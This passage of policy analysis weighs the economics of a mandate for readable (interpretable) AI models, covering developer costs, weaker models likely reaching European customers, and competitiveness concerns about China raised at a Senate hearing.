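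Suppose the EU required readable models, which cost ten times as much as ordinary models of the same quality, and suppose it accounted for a fifth of the developer's sales, or $8 billion. The developer wouldn't build a separate readable model as good as its ordinary one, because that would cost $10 billion to train and nearly $13 billion a year to serve. It might instead spend $1 billion on a readable model that is a year behind. If its European sales then fell to a third of their former level, it would have about $0.3 billion left after paying for training and serving. Sales would probably fall less than that, because every rival in Europe would face the same rule. Most likely, European customers would get older or weaker models, and the developer would keep selling its ordinary models elsewhere.

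European businesses would then compete against foreign ones with better AI, and would lobby against the rule. A US mandate on developers would raise a similar objection about China. At the Senate hearing on the OpenAI attacks, senators were already split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, and a tenfold cost increase for American developers alone would make that objection much stronger. A rule covering all the largest markets would avoid most of this, but those governments would first have to agree on what counts as readable.
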